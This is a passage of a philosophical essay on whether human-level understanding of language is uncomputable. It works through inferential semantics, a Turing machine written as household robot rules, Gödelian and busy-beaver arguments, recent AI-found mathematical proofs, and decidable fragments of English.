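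Bringsjord and colleagues consider a similar objection at the end of their 2021 paper, that their program's knowledge appears "as if by magic". They reply first that they plan to connect their programs to ontologies and knowledge graphs, which are large databases of concepts and facts. They would then have to enter much less by hand, but people designed the concepts in those databases too, and no database records what the Rubensteins mean by "private".

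Their second reply is that a reasoning program might acquire new knowledge by itself. *Learning Ex Nihilo* describes Robert, a guest at a grand dinner, who sees bubbles in his glass and the words "Louis Roederer" on the bottle, and works out that he is drinking expensive Champagne. He infers much else about his hosts without anyone telling him. But Robert already knows what sparkling wine is, which countries make it, and what French looks like. He learns new facts by combining concepts he already has. A robot that already had the concept of privacy could learn in the same way that the notebook is a diary and therefore private. The example doesn't explain how a robot could get that concept, or the concept of wrongness, from reasoning alone.

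A defender of HIS can answer more simply by separating the theory of meaning from the robot. HIS is a theory of what the meaning of a sentence consists in, and it can be right even if only people can write down the inferences. Similarly, a linguist's grammar of Dutch may be correct although the linguist had to learn Dutch to write it. This seems to be a good defence of the theory, and the group can use it because they don't claim that their programs understand. The 2021 paper mentions its lead author's view that AI cannot really understand natural language as people do. He and his colleagues argue that engineers should capture as much of the structure as they can in logic, because a robot that reasons correctly from the formulas is useful whether or not it understands them.

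## The argument that understanding language is uncomputable

The Rensselaer group holds that a robot can be useful without understanding what people say to it. It also makes the stronger claim that no computer could understand language as people do. The theory of meaning and the conclusion come from Bringsjord and colleagues. The numbered premises are a reconstruction of how the theory leads to the conclusion.

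1. The meaning of a sentence is its inferential connections: what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out.
2. To understand a sentence is to be able to determine those connections.
3. English can express at least whatever first-order logic can.
4. No Turing machine can decide first-order entailment.
5. People understand English.

So people can do something that no Turing machine can, and human-level understanding of language is uncomputable.

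Premise 1 summarizes HIS, and premise 4 is the theorem of Church and Turing. The other three are needed because a theory of what meanings are implies nothing about computers without an account of what it takes to grasp a meaning. Premise 5 is more contentious than it sounds, because together with premise 2 it implies that people have an ability no computer has, which is itself disputed. *Will AI Succeed?*, the "Yes" half of a planned debate book in which Bringsjord takes the "No" side, points out that no argument that thought is uncomputable has gained the general acceptance that the halting proof has.

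### A rulebook that runs a Turing machine

Church and Turing's theorem is about formulas, so it may have little to do with how families talk. We can check by writing out a Turing machine as house rules.

Suppose the Rubensteins send Rodney on a night patrol along a row of lamps. Rodney wears a green badge or a red one, and once a minute looks at the nearest lamp and follows this table:

| Badge | Lamp | What Rodney does |
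|---|---|---|
| green | off | switches it on, goes one lamp to the right, changes to red |
| green | on | leaves it on, goes one lamp to the left, changes to red |
| red | off | switches it on, goes one lamp to the left, changes to green |
| red | on | ends the patrol |

The lamps are the machine's tape and the badges are its conditions. A few more sentences complete the rulebook:

- After every minute comes another minute, and every lamp has a next lamp on its left and a next lamp on its right.
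- The lamps to the left and right of Rodney's lamp stay as they are until the next minute.
- At the start, Rodney is at lamp C with the green badge on, and every lamp is off.
- Rodney always follows the table.
- If the patrol ever ends, reading the guest's diary aloud is forbidden.

To find out whether reading the diary is forbidden, we have to follow the patrol. The lamps it reaches are A, B, C and D, from left to right.

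| Minute | Rodney is at | Badge | Lamps already on | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | green | none | C goes on; right; red |
| 1 | D | red | C | D goes on; left; green |
| 2 | C | green | C, D | left; red |
| 3 | B | red | C, D | B goes on; left; green |
| 4 | A | green | B, C, D | A goes on; right; red |
| 5 | B | red | A, B, C, D | the patrol ends |

So reading the diary is forbidden. Each line of the table follows from the one above it by the rules, which makes the table effectively a proof.

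We now change one entry so that when Rodney has the red badge on and finds a lit lamp, Rodney goes one lamp to the right and changes to green instead of ending the patrol. From minute 5, Rodney walks back and forth between B and C forever. The ban no longer follows from the rules, because this endless patrol is a situation in which every rule holds and reading the diary is not forbidden.

Both halves of the reasoning work for any table, with any number of badges. If the patrol ends, we can derive each minute from the rules, including the last, and then derive the ban. If it never ends, the patrol is a counterexample, so the ban doesn't follow. The ban therefore follows exactly when the Turing machine halts. A program that could always tell whether a ban follows from a set of English house rules would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

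No real house has an endless row of lamps. If the rulebook fixes the number of lamps, a program can settle the question by following the patrol until it either ends or repeats an earlier arrangement of lamps, badge and position. But if the rules guarantee only that the numbers of lamps and minutes are finite, the general question of what follows from the rules is again undecidable, by a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

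### Why a simple sentence is enough

The robots' replies need operators for obligation and belief, and Bringsjord and colleagues describe their calculi in *Learning Ex Nihilo* as drawing on higher-order logics with many such operators. The patrol rules use only "every", "if", "and", and relations such as "next to", which is why the group can extend its conclusion to sentences logically simpler than the replies. Adding operators doesn't help a computer, because a test for the richer logic would also have to give the right answers about its first-order part.

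The sentence can be even simpler, such as "Reading the diary is forbidden", which contains no "every" or "if". According to HIS, its meaning includes everything that would support it, and each possible patrol rulebook either supports it or does not. Its meaning therefore contains the answers to infinitely many questions, which is how it can be uncomputable even though no single question is undecidable.

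The patrol also supports premise 3. Speakers can make an English rule strict by adding "without exception", and mathematicians write proofs in English. These points address the objection that English is looser than logic. Without such a phrase, we would normally take "the lamps stay as they are" to allow for a power cut, and a rule with unstated exceptions doesn't strictly entail anything.

Another possible objection is that the argument needs sentences that go on for pages, which nobody understands. In *Natural Language Semantics and Computability*, Moot and Retoré (2016) report a median length of 26 words in a collection of more than 14,000 French sentences, 99% of which have fewer than 80. The sentences in the patrol example are shorter than that. A longer table would require more sentences, not longer ones, and even the extra sentences can be avoided. One of Turing's universal machines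 can imitate all the others, so a single fixed rulebook would be enough, and only the lamps lit at the start would change from one question to the next. Premise 3 is the safest of the reconstructed premises. Families may seldom use the full power of English, and a computer can decide much of what they say, but the premise concerns only what English can express.

### Whether meaning is more than inference, or less

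Parikh, in *Language as Social Software*, gives a reason to doubt premise 1. He imagines a language called Penglish, which is like English except that "potato" means tomato and "tomato" means potato. Jane has no potatoes, John gives her five, and then he asks for three back. How many potatoes does Jane have? The right answer is two in both English and Penglish. A program could answer every such question and still be speaking either language, so its inferences don't determine what "potato" means. Parikh thinks the meaning also depends on what people do at the grocer's, where they ask for potatoes and refuse tomatoes. He adds that a robot able to do this would be in the same position as people are.

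A defender can concede all of this, because the argument does not need premise 1 in its strong form. If meaning consists of inferential connections plus a link to vegetables, then understanding requires both, and adding the link cannot make the inferential connections computable. The weaker premise also has far more supporters. LePore (1998) reports that almost all linguists, philosophers and cognitive scientists accept that some of an expression's inferential relations make up at least part of its meaning. But they disagree about which ones, and if only a few easy inferences count, a computer may be able to determine all of them.

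Moot and Retoré would leave inference out of meaning. They define the semantics of a sentence as the logical formula or formulas it translates into, and they argue that a program can compute these. They use Montague's method with a better dictionary. For example, its entry for "book" covers both the physical object and what is written in it, so it can handle "This book is heavy and interesting." Ambiguity makes the job harder, because a sentence with n quantifier phrases can have up to n! readings. "Every representative of a company saw most samples" has three such phrases but only five readings, because one of the six possible orders makes no sense. Finding the readings can take a very long time in the worst case, but the procedure always finishes.

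Moot and Retoré consider what follows from the formula "a purely logical question" unrelated to the original sentence. They accept that entailment is undecidable even for first-order formulas, so they agree with Bringsjord and colleagues about the theorem and disagree only about whether it concerns meaning. On their definition, Rodney has the meaning of the patrol rules once it has translated them, even if it never finds out whether the diary is forbidden.

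The defender's best reply is that a formula is only another string of symbols. If the robot Rodney translated "Nobody may read private papers" perfectly into a formula but couldn't infer from it that Rodney may not read them, we wouldn't say the robot understood the sentence. That seems right, but it shows only that understanding requires some ability to infer, not the ability to settle every question about what follows.

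Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, explains meaning by intention rather than inference. He starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that a speaker who means something intends the audience to believe it by recognising that intention. To understand Rodney, the children would have to work out what he is trying to get them to believe. Bennett models this formally with a finite set of symbols, because he denies that anyone with finite time and memory can entertain infinitely many propositions. He concludes that a machine could understand us if it had feelings and experiences like ours, though he thinks the language models of 2023 meant nothing by what they wrote.

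On this account, understanding involves nothing uncomputable. But to recognise that Rodney wants them to believe that reading the diary is wrong, the children must already grasp what that belief is, and a defender of premise 1 will say that they grasp it by inference. The appeal to finite memory also proves too much, because a laptop has finite memory and the same reasoning would imply that no question about what a laptop can do is undecidable.

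### All the connections, or only enough of them

Suppose the Rubenstein children know the patrol rules by heart. They can act out any minute of the patrol, and they know that the diary will be forbidden if the patrol ends, but they can't work out whether it will end. We would still say that they understand the rules and know what "forbidden" means.

The main difficulty for the argument is that it needs one sense of "understand" that makes premises 2 and 5 true together. If understanding means being able to settle every connection, premises 1 to 4 rule out computers, but they seem to rule out the children too, which puts premise 5 in doubt. If it means being able to settle enough connections, premise 5 is obviously true, but nothing in the other premises prevents a computer from settling enough as well.

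The best reply uses the linguistic distinction between competence and performance. English speakers know how to form sentences far too long for anyone to say, and we attribute their failure to say them to limited memory and lifespan. Similarly, the children's understanding might extend to every connection in principle, even though they get tired before they reach most of them. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), a paper on what a system could learn from text alone, uses the distinction in a similar way. It counts entailment as necessary for understanding, but suggests a looser definition that would allow for errors of performance.

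But if the children have unlimited time, paper and patience, and keep working by rule, they become the human calculator that Turing designed his machine to imitate. Both they and the machine can follow the patrol as long as it lasts, but neither can always tell that a patrol will never end. To argue that people can overcome this limit, the defender has to claim that they have some insight that doesn't come from following rules. That is a claim about human powers, which no theory of meaning can establish.

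The defender might ask instead where "enough" begins. The children would not understand the rule about private papers if they couldn't apply it to a diary, but they would still understand it if their only failure was not foreseeing the outcome of a long patrol. There is no sharp line between these cases, and perhaps there never will be, given the trouble Quine made for earlier attempts to separate meaning from belief. But no exact number of hairs makes a man bald either, and a blurred boundary is no reason to require "everything" for understanding.

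### Whether semi-decidability suffices

First-order entailment is semi-decidable, so a machine can confirm every entailment that holds. Some inferentialists require no more than this. According to *Logical Semantics, Dialogical Argumentation, and Textual Entailment* (2020), the meaning of a sentence is the knowledge someone needs in order to understand it. Speakers can store only a finite amount, so this knowledge must be finite, or at least a machine must be able to list it from finite data and rules. The consequences of the patrol rules can be listed in this way. The paper counts meeting this condition as an advantage of inferential semantics, since nobody could list all the possible worlds in which a sentence is true. Bringsjord and colleagues also reject possible worlds, but on their theory meaning is uncomputable.

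They have a good reply, which is that understanding includes seeing what does not follow. When the children argue that Ralph does it all the time, Rodney has to see that this doesn't make it all right. Being able to confirm what does follow does not help Rodney see this.

People handle such cases by thinking of a counterexample, or by saying after a while that they don't see how the conclusion follows. A program can do both, but it will sometimes give up too soon, and no general rule for how long to wait would prevent this. If a patrol has two badges and starts with all the lamps off, it either ends by the sixth use of its table or never ends. The Rubensteins' patrol ends on time. With five badges the limit is 47,176,870 uses, as an online collaboration established in 2024. A patrol that long would last almost ninety years at one lamp a minute. No program can work out the limit for every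 number of badges, because a program that did could solve the halting problem by waiting that long.

So a robot with a time limit will make some mistakes about what follows from what. The defender's reply counts against computers in particular only if people avoid those mistakes, and people plainly make them too on patrols of ninety years.

### Knowing a meaning and knowing its consequences

One could also resist premise 2 by saying that we learn a word's meaning from a few rules and work out the consequences later. In Restall's *foundations for truth-conditional semantics* (2025), "if" gets its meaning from a single two-way rule. Someone who can apply this rule knows what "if" means, even if they know little about what follows from all the conditionals they accept. In the same sense, people who know how the chess pieces move understand chess, although they can't say whether White can always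 force a win.

Brandom, an inferentialist himself, opens his Lund University lectures with a related distinction, which he takes from the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, between relations of implication and the practice of inferring. If the children accept the patrol rules and discover that the rules imply a ban, it doesn't follow that the children should believe in the ban, because they may decide to reject one of the rules. The relations of implication could therefore be undecidable even though people who understand the sentences only ever engage in a fairly limited practice of inferring.

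A defender can answer that short rules exist only for logical words, not for words like "cat". As Topos Institute's example of the three-legged cat showed, each inference about cats has exceptions, and nobody can list them all, so to know what "cat" means is to have an open-ended sense of what follows from what. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help the argument much. A machine may still be able to acquire an open-ended skill, and the proof of undecidability relied on "every" and "next to", used in rules that have no exceptions.

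Mathematics provides the clearest cases of understanding a statement without knowing what follows from it. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A ten-year-old can understand this, and can check that 12 is 5 plus 7, without knowing whether anyone can prove it. Nobody had proved it by September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site that an AI had proved a weaker version. In that version, the two numbers need not be prime, but each must have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, so 8 qualifies because it is 2 × 2 × 2. A prime has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture entails the weaker one. Mathematicians saw this at once, years before anyone proved the weaker version. They understood Goldbach's conjecture perfectly well, even though they could settle some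 of its connections easily and others not at all.

Mathematicians understood the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, for 167 years without knowing whether it was true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof in November 2026 that he had produced with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Garud (2026), in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben*, notes that Alpöge does not yet fully understand the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, has since announced that a human proof is emerging. Mathematicians learned from the computer's proof that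 the hypothesis is true, but they already knew what it meant.

A defender of the argument can say that understanding comes in degrees, and that each proof adds a link to the hypergraph and deepens our understanding of the sentence. Mathematicians do talk this way, especially about proofs they can read. But if complete understanding requires the complete hypergraph, then nobody has completely understood Goldbach's conjecture, and "human-level" understanding is partial. The argument gives no reason to think a computer couldn't have partial understanding.

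Dummett, a founder of the tradition to which HIS belongs, offered a different account of what understanding requires. In his view, to understand a mathematical sentence is to be able to recognise a proof of it when someone presents one. A computer can always check a proof, even when finding one is hopeless. An inferentialist who accepts premise 1 can therefore replace premise 2 with Dummett's condition, and the conclusion no longer follows. The defender may object that a robot that relied on other people for every proof would be a poor companion. That is true, but a robot that found the short proofs itself and checked the long ones would be much more like us.

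### What "wrong" adds to the argument

The only moral word in the patrol rulebook is "forbidden", and it appears once, in the last rule. If we replace that rule with "If the patrol ever ends, the kettle is hot", the proof still works, and the meaning of "the kettle is hot" is uncomputable for the same reason.

Bringsjord and colleagues could still defend their choice of example. Moral rules are often about relations between people, such as never breaking a promise to someone who relies on it. Rules without relations would fall within monadic logic, which a computer can decide. Household robots will also have to deal with moral rules.

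Moral language adds a complication when permission is only the absence of a prohibition, as it was for Ralph. In that case, "that would be wrong" is semi-decidable, but "that's fine" is not. If the patrol never ends, reading the diary is permitted, but no general method could confirm this for every such patrol. The same asymmetry occurs outside morality, for example with "safe" if it means that no danger follows from the rules.

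### Putnam on interpretation

Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that we cannot reduce interpretation (deciding what other people mean by their words) to an algorithm unless that algorithm is one for human intelligence as a whole.

His reason was that interpreting people means judging what it would be reasonable for them to believe. Physicists changed their theory of the electron drastically in the early twentieth century, yet we take them to have been talking about the same particles throughout. By contrast, we say that the "phlogiston" eighteenth-century chemists used to explain fire did not exist. We reach these verdicts by considering what the speakers were trying to explain and how much of it they got right, since counting shared beliefs would not give us both. Almost anything we know could turn out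 to be relevant to that judgment.

Putnam's argument concerns an earlier task than the one in premise 4. The patrol proof assumes that someone has already written the rules down exactly, and shows that it can be impossible to work out what follows from them. Putnam's argument is about deciding whether the Müllers mean the same thing by "private" as the Rubensteins do. That makes it more relevant to a household robot, which will have to interpret "private" far more often than it will have to reason about an endless patrol. It also bears directly on the question of who writes the formulas, a task the Rensselaer group's systems leave to people.

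However, Putnam's argument doesn't prove that anything is uncomputable. Such a proof needs an exact definition of the right answers, and he thought no one could give one for interpretation. His conclusion is also conditional, because it doesn't rule out that a program with general intelligence could interpret people as well as we do. The argument from HIS, if sound, would rule out even that.

Parikh's example of a program that multiplies suggests a more radical possibility, that what a program computes depends on how we read its strings. Suppose a computer stores the number n as a string of n letters, and turns the strings *aa* and *aaa* into *aaaaaa*. It has multiplied 2 by 3. But if we decide that a string of n + 1 letters stands for n, then the same process has taken 1 and 2 and returned 5, and the computer is computing the function (m + 1)(n + 1) − 1. Nothing in the running of the program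 settles which function it computes. Parikh compares this to Quine's thesis that everything a people say and do is compatible with more than one translation of their language.

If Quine is right, the question of what the Müllers really mean by "private" may have several equally good answers. That would weaken the claim that meaning is uncomputable, because a program that produces any one of several equally correct translations has made no mistake.

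## Whether people can do what no computer can

Quine's doubts about translation apply to people and computers alike. To show that the two differ in what they can do with language, the Rensselaer group must show that people have an ability that no Turing machine has. Logicians call such an ability hypercomputation. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s that human minds have it, and Bringsjord has added several arguments.

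### Gödel's theorem and an endless patrol

In 1931 Gödel proved that if a formal system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms a machine can list, then some true sentence about numbers can't be proved in it. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1959 that minds can't be machines, because we can see that the sentence is true and the machine can't prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

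One of Penrose's versions is about computations that never stop, so we can restate it with Rodney's night patrols. Suppose that a single program, M, contains every sound method people have for showing that a patrol will never end. Given a rulebook, M stops only if it has shown that the patrol is endless. The argument then runs:

1. We can write a rulebook whose patrol imitates M at work on that same rulebook, and ends exactly when M stops.
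2. If M stopped, it would have shown that the patrol never ends, yet the patrol would end.
3. M makes no mistakes, so M never stops.
4. Therefore the patrol never ends.
5. We have just shown this and M cannot, so M does not contain all our methods.

Since M could be any program, no program contains them all.

The standard reply, which Putnam gave in 1960, is that step 3 assumes too much. We can prove only that *if* M makes no mistakes, the patrol never ends, and M can prove this conditional too. To prove outright that the patrol never ends, we would have to know that M makes no mistakes, and M is supposed to be the whole of human mathematical reasoning. Even great logicians have been wrong about much smaller systems. Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few logical laws, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that those laws led to a contradiction. Gödel also proved that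 a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if we were such a system, we should expect to be unable to prove that we are consistent.

Lucas answered that an inconsistent person would believe anything, since everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, and people don't believe everything. But a program can avoid this too, by withdrawing a premise whenever it finds a contradiction. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows only that if I am a machine, I can't work out which one. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel claimed only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, though he believed the first.

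Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument wouldn't be enough for the Rensselaer group. It would show that for every program there is some patrol on which people do better, but not that people can tell, for every patrol, whether it ends. People would need that ability to understand the patrol rules if understanding them meant settling all their consequences.

### Imagining a person with no time limit

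Bringsjord agrees that Penrose's argument fails, and published a refutation of it with Hong Xiao in 2000, but he accepts its conclusion. In *Superminds* (2003), he and his Rensselaer colleague Michael Zenzen hold that people do ordinary computation, go beyond what Turing machines can compute, and also have conscious experience, which they think no kind of information processing can explain.

One argument that people can do what no computer can is that mathematicians reason about the infinite. In some logics, a formula can be infinitely long and an inference can have infinitely many premises. In such a logic, we could infer that Rodney's patrol never ends from "it has not ended at minute 0", "it has not ended at minute 1", and so on forever. Neither a Turing machine nor a mathematician could finish reading those premises. In practice, mathematicians write finite proofs about infinite formulas,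 and a computer can check those proofs. To use the inference about the patrol, we would also need a finite argument that covers every minute, for example that Rodney is walking back and forth between the same two lamps.

*The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004), by Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas, argues from what we can imagine. No Turing machine could possibly solve the halting problem, but we can imagine a person solving it by carrying out infinitely many steps in a finite time. The paper concludes that solving it is possible for people, and therefore that people are not Turing machines.

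We can equally well imagine a laptop that does the same, so by the same reasoning a laptop is not a Turing machine. In a sense it isn't, since a Turing machine is a mathematical object and a laptop is a physical one. But that doesn't mean laptops can solve the halting problem, and the imaginary person gives us no better reason to think the Rubenstein children can.

### The busy-beaver argument

A later argument depends on something people might really do. It uses the busy beaver contest, which the mathematician Tibor Radó described in 1962. All the lamps are off at the start, and the aim is to leave as many on as possible with a patrol that eventually ends. Radó wrote Σ(n) for the largest number possible with n badges. The Rubensteins' two-badge patrol left four lamps on, which is the most possible with two badges. The maximum is one lamp with one badge, six with three, and thirteen with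 four. Like the time limit for patrols, Σ is uncomputable.

Bringsjord and others at Rensselaer presented the argument in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006). Hertel's sympathetic talk, *Hypercomputing Minds* (2020), reduces it to two statements. The first is the view that Bringsjord's group rejects, that every person is a Turing machine whose complexity is no greater than some fixed number k. The second is the group's premise that if the human mind can compute Σ(n), it can eventually compute Σ(n + 1). People know Σ(1), so by repeating this step they can eventually compute Σ(n) for any n. No single machine can do that, so people are not machines of limited complexity.

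The limit k is there because, for any particular n, some machine simply prints the right number. A mind could keep up by turning into a bigger machine each time. Gödel suggested something like this when he objected that Turing wrongly treated the mind as having a fixed, finite number of states. He thought a mind might have finitely many states at each stage of its development, while the number grew towards infinity. *Supermachines and Superminds*, by contrast, holds that human beings, like all known organisms and artefacts, are probably finite-state machines, which are weaker than Turing machines because they have no tape to extend. If we allow a mind to grow without limit, it seems fair to let a computer have more memory whenever it needs it.

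Hertel supports the premise about people with numerical evidence from work on Σ(5). There are about 63 trillion five-badge patrols. In 1990 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock published the one that turned out to run longest before ending. It leaves 4,098 lamps on, so Σ(5) is at least 4,098. To show that it is exactly 4,098, someone had to prove that every other patrol either never ends or leaves no more than 4,098 lamps on. Known methods left 1,676,482 patrols undecided, and Hertel showed that 1,468,620 of those never end. His method is to record the lamps over many steps, look for a pattern, and prove by induction that it continues forever. In one of his examples, Rodney would keep returning to the end of a row of lit lamps, and the row would be two lamps longer each time.

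This is poor evidence that people have a power computers lack, because Hertel's induction proofs are automated. The online collaboration that later settled the five-badge case also relied heavily on programs, including one that checked the final proof.

The premise that people can always find the next value of Σ becomes much harder to believe as the number of states grows. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a machine with fewer than 8,000 states that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, cannot prove to run forever. Nearly all of mathematics can be derived from those axioms. At some point not far beyond that size, then, people could find the next value of Σ only by adopting new axioms that they knew to be true, and they would have to keep doing so without end. The arguments of Lucas and Penrose require us to know that our present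 reasoning is free of error, and the busy-beaver argument extends that requirement to all our future reasoning. *A new Gödelian argument* describes its case as "intended to be formidable, not conclusive".

### Conversation as a complex system

An argument that computers will never converse as people do need not credit people with hypercomputation. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that brains obey the laws of physics. They argue that to match human intelligence, we would have to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. They say we can't build such models for complex systems, and the neurocognitive system is complex. They conclude that no machine will ever match human intelligence, or even a crow's.

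Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex, roughly, if its behaviour depends on much more of its history than the last step or two, and if we lose information by averaging over it. Conversation fits this well, since what Ralph's "fine" means to the Müller children may depend on something their father said last week. A program that learns from sample conversations needs them to resemble the ones it will later take part in. Landgrebe and Smith deny that there is any distribution from which to draw adequate samples, because people shape what they say by their intentions of the moment. They expect conversation programs to fail badly, for example by answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

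William Rapaport, who wrote the "Yes" half of *Will AI Succeed?*, replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He points out that "we cannot model complex systems" can mean that no known mathematics will do it or that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on the second claim, which they compare to the impossibility of solving the halting problem. That impossibility has been proved, but their claim about future mathematics rests on the opinions of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg and the observation that nothing in sight looks promising. Bringsjord shares their pessimism about machines but also rejects this argument for it. He remarked to Rapaport that a cup of coffee is a complex system too, and that one can model it, and build something corresponding to it, without the mathematics that such systems are supposed to require.

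Rapaport's other reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on what mathematicians may discover. He asks why a program would need to predict a conversation to take part in one. People don't have perfect models of each other. They miss puns, and they sometimes say the wrong thing in an emergency. He adds that a model has to leave things out to be useful, just as a balloonist does better without knowing where every atom of gas is. If Rodney misjudges the children's mood about as often as their parents do, then an imperfect model is enough to give Rodney a human level of skill.

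This leaves open how good an imperfect model can get, which we can learn only from experience. Landgrebe and Smith, whose book came out shortly before ChatGPT, thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. In 2023 Rapaport already thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately. By the time he published *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), ordinary people were talking to language models every day for answers, advice and company. Rapaport doesn't conclude that these models understand what they are told, and he still finds important features of intelligence missing from them.

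### All entailments, or fewer

The arguments from Gödel and from busy beavers do not show that people can settle every entailment, and Landgrebe and Smith never claim that people can. So the Rensselaer group still cannot define understanding strictly enough to exclude computers without also excluding people.

One possible reply is that human-level understanding is uncomputable even though it does not require getting every entailment right. A set of questions can leave out some entailments and still include more than any program can answer correctly. Suppose we define human-level understanding as getting right whatever a competent speaker would get right, given enough time. Competent speakers would make mistakes about some patrols, but perhaps no program could match them on the rest.

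That is consistent, but a defender would have to show that no program can get right everything that competent speakers do. Church and Turing's theorem can't show this, because it is about entailment, not speakers. The defender would need an argument like Penrose's or the busy-beaver argument, and would have to repair it first.

Suppose that, in an experiment, the Rubenstein children correctly classified a million patrols as ending or endless. That would be astonishing, but a computer could give the same answers from a stored table, as it could for any finite record of human judgments. A finite record of successes couldn't prove that people are machines either. Any evidence that people hypercompute has to come from how they reach their answers. Programs already use the methods that people can explain for patrols, such as following the steps, spotting a repetition, or proving by induction that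 a pattern continues.

### Hard proofs that AI systems found in 2026

A defender could say that the important step is the one people can't explain, when a mathematician suddenly sees how to prove something. A machine that lists every proof will eventually reach any given one, but for most interesting theorems this would take far too long to be practical. Until recently, the people who proved such theorems seemed to have a sense of where to look that no program had.

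One such theorem began as a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. It concerns any formula that turns a long list of yes-or-no answers into a number between 0 and 1 and never multiplies more than d of the answers together. If the result varies a good deal from one list to another, the conjecture says, then at least one answer makes a noticeable difference by itself, however long the list is. This implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random data by looking up enormously less of it than ordinary computers must. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that some experts and graduate students built their whole research programmes around the conjecture, and that an attempted proof in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

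In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that its research system had found using an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof shows that the most influential answer makes a difference of at least about 1/d⁶. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote about it, but he had reason to trust it because the proof checker Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. Four of these experts had already written *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which divides the proof into four main steps. They used Anthropic's public models to help them understand it.

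The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a better test of whether a machine can tell what does *not* follow. It is about walking from one corner of a flat-sided solid to another along its edges. On a cube, three edges are always enough. Solids can have more than three dimensions, and the conjecture was that the longest walk needed never grows faster than some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that he ran an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it, without success. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof, along with a proof of the sunflower conjecture, the subject of Kalai's other collaboration.

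Researchers had no shared intuition about whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some expected it to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. An AI disproved it by constructing a family of counterexamples. Huiberts passes on an AI's estimate that the smallest has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, far too many for anyone to picture. Huiberts had not read the proof but believed it because it has a Lean certificate.

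These systems run on ordinary computers, so a Turing machine could do whatever they did. Finding proofs this hard therefore doesn't require hypercomputation, and people's ability to find equally hard ones is no evidence that people hypercompute. The models learned from human mathematics, but mathematicians also learn from other people's proofs. People also chose the questions, though thinking of a good conjecture is a different skill from settling it.

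The proofs have no effect on undecidability. Each one settles a single question or a family of cases, and even a very long list of them is not a method for settling every question. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried his conjecture, so he was surprised that it was missing from a large batch of results OpenAI had published in October. Later models will settle questions that today's models can't, but the halting proof applies to those models too.

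The October batch also bears on whether understanding a sentence means being able to settle its connections. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the batch contained 372 results and that people understood almost none of the proofs when they came out. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She said the AI's version read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". OpenAI's model had settled a connection that she had not. If that were all understanding required, the model would have understood the conjecture better than she did at the time, which is hard to believe.

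## How much of ordinary language a computer can decide

Families ask a robot practical questions, such as whether it may read aloud the notebook on the table. They state their rules in short sentences with words like "every", "no", "who" and "him". Whether a program can always work out what follows from these rules depends on which of those words they contain.

### House rules with only "every", "some" and "no"

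In *More Fragments of Language*, Pratt-Hartmann and Third (2006) study fragments of English, which are natural groups of sentences whose meanings native speakers agree on. For each fragment, they ask how hard it is to decide whether a set of sentences is consistent, meaning that it describes a possible situation. Anyone who can decide this can also decide what follows from what, because a ban, for example, follows from the house rules exactly when the rules are inconsistent with the denial of the ban.

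The simplest fragment is the language of Aristotle's syllogisms. Each sentence connects two nouns by means of "every", "some" or "no", and it may contain "not", as in "some letter is not a diary". Suppose the Rubensteins write these rules in it, using "forbidden text" for anything Rodney must not read aloud:

1. Every diary is a private paper.
2. Every unopened letter is a private paper.
3. Every private paper is a forbidden text.
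4. Every recipe is a kitchen paper.
5. No kitchen paper is a forbidden text.

The program tests whether diaries are forbidden by assuming that some diary is not, giving that diary every label the rules require, and checking for a contradiction.

| Question | What the program supposes | Labels the rules add | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are diaries forbidden? | some diary is not a forbidden text | private paper, forbidden text | clash, so yes |
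| Are recipes forbidden? | some recipe is not a forbidden text | kitchen paper | no clash, so no ban follows |
| Do the rules clear recipes? | some recipe is a forbidden text | kitchen paper | clash with rule 5, so yes |
| Are postcards forbidden? | some postcard is not a forbidden text | none | no clash, so no ban follows |
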